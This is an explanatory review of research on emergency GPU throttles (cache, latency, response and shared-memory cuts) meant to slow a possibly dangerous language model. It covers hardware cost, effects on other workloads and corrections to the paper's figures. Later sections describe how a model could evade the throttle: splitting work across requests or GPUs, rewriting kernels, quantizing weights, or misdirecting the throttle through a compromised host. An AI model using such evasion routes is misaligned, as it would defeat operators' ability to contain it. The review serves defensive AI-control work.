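The researchers also tried removing whole sets. This changes which addresses share a set, and at some settings too many addresses ended up in the same one. Removing more sets therefore didn't always slow prefill more, so they rejected the method as unstable.

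The latency throttle holds each request for extra cycles before the L2 cache handles it. A core that is waiting for data can switch to another group of threads if one is ready. Prefill has plenty of arithmetic to do in the meantime, which hides the delay, but decode has little, so most of the delay adds to its running time.

The response throttle limits how often the cache sends data back. The cache has separate banks, and each bank needs a credit to send a response. A counter issues one credit every few cycles, with a maximum interval of eight. The throttle mostly affects prefill, when the arithmetic units need a steady supply of data from the cache.

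The last throttle acts on the shared memory inside each core. This memory has 32 banks, all of which can normally serve a request in the same cycle. The throttle makes groups of banks take turns, so that at the deepest setting only four can serve requests at once. Malek developed the idea in an undergraduate thesis. In *The AI Kill Switch*, Malek (2026) compared cuts throughout the memory system in a simulator, found that restricting these banks worked well, and designed a circuit in RTL to do it.

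All four throttles can change level within one clock cycle after the chip has authenticated the trigger.

#### Hardware cost

Ma and Forzani measure cost in flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. To shrink the cache, each bank needs a table showing which of its ways stay open at each setting. For an A100 with eight settings, the count is:

16 ways × 8 settings × 40 banks = 5,120 flip-flops

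The paper gives this figure as "per level", but it already covers all eight levels, and each level needs only 640. The response throttle needs 10,400 flip-flops and the latency throttle 10,680. The shared-memory throttle needs none, because it only adds logic for choosing which request goes first.

The total is about 26,200 flip-flops. At roughly 25 transistors each, they need about 655,000 transistors, less than a thousandth of 1% of the 80 billion on an H100. This estimate excludes the logic around the flip-flops and the circuit that checks the trigger, but both should also be small on a chip that size.

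However, the count for the latency throttle is probably too low. It includes only one register per bank, which can hold one waiting request. If that request waited for the maximum of 1,600 cycles and blocked those behind it, the 40 banks together could accept only one request every 40 cycles. Prefill would then lose far more than 3% of its speed. The simulated results make sense only if many requests can wait at once.

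In the worst case, a new request would reach every bank in every cycle, and the waiting requests would take up about 16 million bits, or around 5% of the capacity of the A100's L2 cache. A chip designer could probably find the space, but storing the requests would take much more hardware than 10,680 flip-flops.

### How much each throttle slows the model

The table shows the losses at the deepest setting, which leaves an eighth of the resource or makes the latency eight times as long. The researchers used the prefill kernel to measure the settling time, which is how long the speed takes to stabilise after a cut.

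| Throttle | Speed lost in prefill | Speed lost in decode | Settling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer L2 ways | 80% | 3% | About 80,000 cycles (57 microseconds) |
| Added L2 latency | 3% | 80% | No figure |
| Fewer L2 responses | 66% | 19% | 5,000–7,000 cycles (4–5 microseconds) |
| Fewer shared-memory ports | 63% | 17% | About 5,000 cycles (4 microseconds) |

The paper converts 80,000 cycles into about 50 milliseconds, which is a thousand times too long. At the A100's 1,410 MHz:

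80,000 cycles ÷ 1,410,000,000 cycles per second ≈ 57 microseconds

The error makes the mechanism seem slower than it is. At 8 milliseconds per token, a model could generate about six tokens in 50 milliseconds, but 57 microseconds is less than a hundredth of the time it needs to generate one.

Shrinking the cache takes the longest to work because the chip doesn't erase data already stored in the closed ways. Programs can still read that data, so the full effect appears only once the model is using other data, which happens quickly during prefill. A program that kept rereading a small amount of data might benefit from the closed ways for longer.

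There is no settling time for added latency because decode's slowdown doesn't show up clearly in instructions per cycle. The cores keep issuing instructions at a similar rate for most of the kernel, and then a few threads take a very long time to finish. Since decode kernels are usually short, the slowdown should still appear within a single token.

#### Choosing a throttle for the request

No single throttle slows both prefill and decode much, so the choice depends on what the model is doing. Suppose a customer sends an 8,000-token prompt to the 8-billion-parameter model on an A100 and gets a 500-token reply. Prefill takes at least 0.4 seconds and decode takes 4 seconds. Shrinking the cache would increase the total from 4.4 to about 6.1 seconds, while adding latency would increase it to about 20.4 seconds.

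Batching makes it harder to choose a throttle because the best one depends on batch size. When the researchers varied the number of tokens in one multiplication from 128 to 4,096, added latency worked best on small batches and the other three throttles worked best on large ones, with the crossover between 512 and 1,024 tokens. Servers often process one customer's prompt together with other customers' replies, which can put a batch in this middle range. An operator might then need two throttles to get the effect that one has on a small or large batch.

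Long conversations weaken the latency throttle. Attention, the step in which a model looks back at earlier tokens, reads the KV cache instead of the weights. Ma and Forzani found that attention during decode is far less sensitive to L2 latency than the matrix multiplications are. This had little effect on their totals because the conversations were fairly short, averaging 2,048 tokens, and attention took only a small part of the running time.

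The effect could be larger for the operator's model. With 32 requests of 2,000 tokens each, the KV cache accounts for about a third of the data that the GPU reads at each step. If running time is proportional to the data read, and the throttle makes the work on the weights take five times as long without slowing attention, the model would keep 28% of its speed instead of 20%. With 8,000 tokens per request, it would keep 44%. Agents often build up long histories, so the throttle might be weakest against the models that an operator would most want to slow.

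### Combining two throttles

Using two throttles together can slow a model by more or less than their separate effects suggest. If each one halves the speed and they act independently, the model should keep a quarter of its speed. The researchers compare the real result with this expectation using a correlation score:

score = log[(P with both cuts × P with no cuts) ÷ (P with cut A × P with cut B)]

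They define P as performance and write that a positive score means the cuts amplify each other, but with that definition the formula gives a negative score when they do. Suppose two cuts each halve the speed on their own but together leave only 20% of it, which is worse than the expected 25%. If P is speed, the score is log[(0.2 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5)] = log 0.8, which is negative. If P is running time, the score is log[(5 × 1) ÷ (2 × 2)] = log 1.25, which is positive. The description is therefore correct only if P stands for running time.

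Most pairs of restrictions had overlapping effects, because once one part of the memory system limits the model's speed, restricting another makes less difference. In prefill, shrinking the L2 cache amplified the effect of a slower DRAM clock or longer DRAM latency, because a smaller cache sends more requests to the slowed DRAM. In decode, the pair that amplified each other was a slower DRAM clock and a narrower DRAM connection.

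These combinations would be bad for the simulation because they all involve DRAM, which every job on the GPU uses. The researchers advise against DRAM cuts when harm to other jobs is a concern.

### Six other programs

To test whether the throttles spare other work, the researchers ran six programs from CUDA Samples, NVIDIA's collection of example code. The programs cover scientific computing, format conversion and graphics. The three L2 throttles slowed them far less than they slowed the language-model kernels. The shared-memory throttle also slowed them far less, except for a program called FDTD3d.

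The exception matters for the engineering team because FDTD3d, the one program that the shared-memory throttle failed to spare, is probably the most similar of the six to the simulation in the example. FDTD3d is a stencil program, which means it updates each point on a grid using the values of nearby points. Many fluid solvers work the same way, and they often keep the nearby values in shared memory to avoid fetching them repeatedly.

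The other five results also need some caution. The researchers used the default settings, and example programs often handle small amounts of data to finish quickly. A program whose data fits in a small part of the cache would slow down little when the cache shrinks, but a two-day simulation with a large grid might slow down more.

Like many fluid solvers, decode attention reads a great deal of data from DRAM and reuses little of it, and it was not very sensitive to L2 latency. A simulation limited by bandwidth might therefore cope well with the throttle that slows decode most. But the decode multiplications also depend heavily on memory, and they lost 80% of their speed. Only a test of the solver itself could show whether it responds more like decode attention or the decode multiplications.

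For comparison, the researchers disabled some of the GPU's cores. This slowed prefill but also slowed nearly every other program, so it was much less selective than the memory throttles. Disabling cores would also be a poor way to slow decode. Yuan and Long (2026) report in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* that a GPU's arithmetic units run at less than 10% of their capacity during decode, so many of them could be disabled before decode slowed.

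The comparison assumes that the chip can't disable only one job's cores. If the model and the simulation ran on separate cores, disabling only the model's would spare the simulation. The result therefore applies more to a GPU that runs one job at a time than to a shared one.

### Two jobs under one throttle

Ma and Forzani simulated each program alone and compared its speed before and after the cut in memory resources. They never simulated an AI job and a non-AI job together, so their claim that a throttle would protect a neighbouring job is an inference.

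That conclusion could be wrong because the L2 throttles, as designed, apply to the whole chip. They shrink the cache for the simulation as well as the language model, and both jobs share the space that remains. The single-job measurements show how well the simulation would run with a small cache of its own, but not how well it would run if a model in prefill kept pushing its data out of a shared cache.

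When a throttle caps the responses that the L2 cache can send, the effect on other workloads could depend heavily on how the cache divides the remaining responses. In an example with invented numbers, a simulation needs 10% of the cache's full response capacity, and the throttle leaves 12.5%. The simulation runs at full speed when it is alone, but slows down when it shares the GPU with a language model in prefill whose demand is 80%. If the cache divides the remaining responses in proportion to demand, the simulation gets about 1.4% and runs at about a seventh of its normal speed. If the cache divides them equally, the simulation gets 6.25% and keeps about 62% of its speed.

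Added latency should cause less trouble of this kind. In the simulated decode runs, it made the model send requests more slowly, which shortened the queues for DRAM and left other parts of the memory system less busy. That could leave more bandwidth for the simulation. But the simulation's own requests would also wait longer, so it might gain or lose overall.

#### Aiming a throttle at one job

The shared-memory throttle is the easiest to apply to the language model alone, because each core has its own shared memory. If the two jobs run on separate cores, as they do under MIG, the chip could restrict only the model's cores. The researchers point out that the other cores could still use the memory system normally. This would protect even a solver like FDTD3d.

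The drawback of this throttle is that it reduces decode speed by only 17%. It could delay a model that reads long documents, but a chatbot would still write at 83% of its normal speed.

A designer might also be able to limit the L2 throttles to the language model. The way-closing method is based on an Intel feature that gives different programs on a CPU different parts of the cache. Ma and Forzani simplified the circuit by leaving out the part that identifies which processor is making a request. Restoring that part could let the chip close cache ways only to the model.

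Under MIG, each partition has its own part of the L2 cache and each bank has its own copy of the throttle, so the chip could restrict only the banks in the model's partition. Under time-slicing, it could turn a throttle on when the model's turn starts and off when the simulation's turn starts. Even the slowest throttle settles in 57 microseconds, which is short compared with a 2-millisecond turn.

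Nobody has tested these versions. The chip would also need a reliable way to identify which partition or turn belongs to the model. If the driver supplied that information, a model that controlled the host could make the chip slow the simulation instead.

### A graphics card with less bandwidth

NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5090D V2 provides some evidence of how different programs respond to a loss of memory bandwidth. NVIDIA introduced this gaming card for the Chinese market in August 2025 to comply with American export restrictions. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 limits AI performance even more*, it has the same 170 cores as the earlier RTX 5090D but 25% less memory bandwidth (1,344 GB a second instead of 1,792) and 24 GB of memory instead of 32 GB.

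Games barely slowed down. Tom's Hardware's *Early RTX 5090D V2 benchmarks* reports tests by the Chinese site Yesky in which Cyberpunk 2077 went from 290 to 289 frames a second at 4K, and Borderlands 3 went from 164 to 161. The largest drop was about 2% among the games with published figures for both cards, and about 3% in 3DMark, a set of graphics tests.

AI work slowed more than gaming did. In *China-Exclusive RTX 5090 D V2 Benchmarks Reveal 2% Slower Gaming Performance*, Khan describes tests by Expreview in which Llama models ran up to 10% slower. This is well below the 25% slowdown expected if bandwidth alone determined speed, possibly because the tests also included prompt processing, which depends less on DRAM.

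In the same tests, rendering lost as much performance as the language models, and often more. The gap was 10.5% to 19% in three scenes in Blender, a 3D rendering program, and about 7.5% to 20% in V-Ray, another renderer. The language model results alone fit Ma's original idea that less bandwidth hurts AI more than other work, but the rendering results do not.

The evidence on rendering is mixed. The rendering company Renderjuice lists Blender scores of 14,991 in *RTX 5090 D for Blender* and 14,898 in *RTX 5090 D v2 for Blender*, a difference of 0.6%. Khan attributes the losses Expreview measured to the smaller memory capacity, which would make them weak evidence about bandwidth. NVIDIA cut capacity and bandwidth together, so these tests can't separate their effects.

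The results suggest that non-AI work should not be treated as one group. A throttle that doesn't slow games might still slow a renderer or a fluid solver.

Export controls have also led researchers to ask whether designers could build this selectivity permanently into chips. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) explored designs that would comply with American limits on processing power and device bandwidth. Their best designs ran prefill 4% faster and decode 27% faster than an existing restricted chip, which suggests that decode had more to gain from the changes the rules allowed.

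They also describe how policymakers could specify chips that run games well but are inherently limited in AI performance. They argue that details of a chip's architecture predict its speed on a given workload much better than its theoretical computing power does. This supports the general approach of throttling particular resources. But a gaming chip's limits are permanent, so an operator who needs to run AI at full speed until an emergency couldn't use one.

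### What a model can do at a fifth of its speed

On an A100, the 8-billion-parameter model generates 125 tokens a second for a single request. An 80% cut would reduce that to 25, which is still faster than most people read. A user might notice the slowdown but could still use the chatbot.

Whether this is slow enough depends on how long the operator needs to respond:

tokens before the response = response time × normal speed × fraction of speed left

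If the operator needs an hour, the throttled model can generate 90,000 tokens in a single sequence, compared with 450,000 at full speed. Throttling would keep an attack that needs 300,000 tokens from finishing within that hour, but would only slow one that needs 50,000.

The throttle works better against harm that has a deadline. A model that has to react within 100 milliseconds could generate about 12 tokens at full speed but only 2 after the cut, too few to reason about its next move before acting. The same applies to a model trying to break into a system before defenders repair a flaw, though its deadline could be hours or days away.

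Slowing a model fivefold can give the operator less time than expected. The throttle doesn't slow the tools that an agent uses on other machines, so if an agent normally spends half its time waiting for them, its task would take only three times as long. A server also works on many requests at once. With 32 requests at 12 milliseconds per step, it normally generates about 2,700 tokens a second in total, and the throttle would still leave it about 530. If the model could divide its task among those requests, the operator would have much less time than the speed of one reply suggests.

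The model could also recover its total output by running on five throttled GPUs instead of one, though each reply would still be slow. An operator would therefore have to throttle every chip the model could reach, including those where it wasn't yet running.

A throttle is therefore most useful while nobody is sure how serious the threat is, which is the case Ma and Forzani have in mind. If the operator already knows that the model is dangerous, stopping it is better, provided that the shutdown mechanism still works.

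### Rewriting the software

The researchers claim that software can't get around the throttles. The model has no access to the control, and the CUTLASS kernels already divide up their work efficiently, so they expect rewriting the kernels would recover very little. They didn't test this by redesigning or retuning the kernels for the restricted chip and measuring them again.

The claim is strongest for the cap on responses, because a program that needs a certain amount of data from the L2 cache can't make the cache send it any faster. It is weaker for latency, which programmers routinely hide by requesting data before they need it. The relationship is:

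data arriving per second = data in flight ÷ waiting time

"Data in flight" means data that the cores have requested but not yet received. If the wait gets longer, a program can keep the same speed by having more requests open at once. An extra 1,600 cycles is about 1.1 microseconds on an A100, so the GPU would need about 2.3 MB more data in flight to keep receiving 2.0 trillion bytes a second. The 108 cores have about 17.7 MB of shared memory in total, so there is room to store the data when it arrives.

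The A100 might be unable to track that many requests, or the throttle's own buffers might fill up and block them. But prefill already hides almost all of the same delay, which suggests that a better decode kernel could hide at least some of it.

The simulated results also suggest that the decode kernel had room to improve. When the researchers cut the DRAM clock to an eighth of its original rate, decode lost 68% of its speed. A kernel that had been using all the DRAM bandwidth should have lost 87.5%. This one kept 32% of its speed with 12.5% of the bandwidth, so it was probably using no more than about 39% of the full bandwidth before the cut. A kernel that kept more data in flight might be faster both with and without the throttle.

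Added latency is the only one of the four throttles that slows decode by more than a fifth. If a model could rewrite its kernels to hide the delay, the operator would have little other means to slow decode.

#### Using less data for each token

A model could also reduce the amount of data it has to read by storing its weights in 4 bits each instead of 16, which would shrink the operator's model from about 16 GB to about 4 GB. If decode sped up in proportion, the throttled model would go from 25 tokens a second to 100, not far below its original 125. Ma and Forzani would count a switch to a simpler model as a success, because the throttle would have forced the AI to become less capable. But compressing weights to 4 bits often reduces quality only slightly, so the loss of capability could be small.

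Another method is speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks the predictions together. With 128 requests and eight predicted tokens for each, the large model would process 1,024 tokens in one multiplication. That is at the upper end of the crossover range, where adding latency is no longer most effective. The operator could also shrink the cache, but that could slow the simulation more.

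AI developers have already adapted their software to limited hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained on the H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. According to ICLE, an American research centre on law and economics, DeepSeek reprogrammed 20 of the chip's 132 processing units to cope with the limited bandwidth. This shows that engineers who know about a restriction can design around part of its effect. It doesn't show that anyone could defeat a cache throttle, because the H800's limit was on traffic between chips.

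DeepSeek's engineers could plan for a permanent restriction, but an emergency throttle would arrive without warning. A model would need time to notice it, write new kernels and test them, all at reduced speed. However, the throttle designs are public, so a model could learn how the throttle works and prepare in advance.

#### Newer chips

Ma and Forzani expect the throttles to work on newer GPUs, which still depend on an L2 cache and shared memory. Hardware trends give this some support. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, peak computing speed grew about sevenfold from the A100 to the B200, while memory bandwidth grew only about fourfold. A workload would therefore need an arithmetic intensity of about 270 operations per byte, up from 156, before computation became its limit. More of a model's work would be limited by memory, so the latency throttle might stay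 effective at larger batch sizes.

Newer chips are also better at hiding delays. NVIDIA's GPUs from the H100's generation onward have a Tensor Memory Accelerator, which moves large blocks of data while the cores do other work. The researchers note that this data still passes through the L2 cache, so the throttles would still affect it. That is true of the limits on cache size and responses, but a program could hide added latency by using the accelerator to fetch large blocks early. The simulations covered only an A100, so the 80% loss in decode may not carry over to the H100 in the example.
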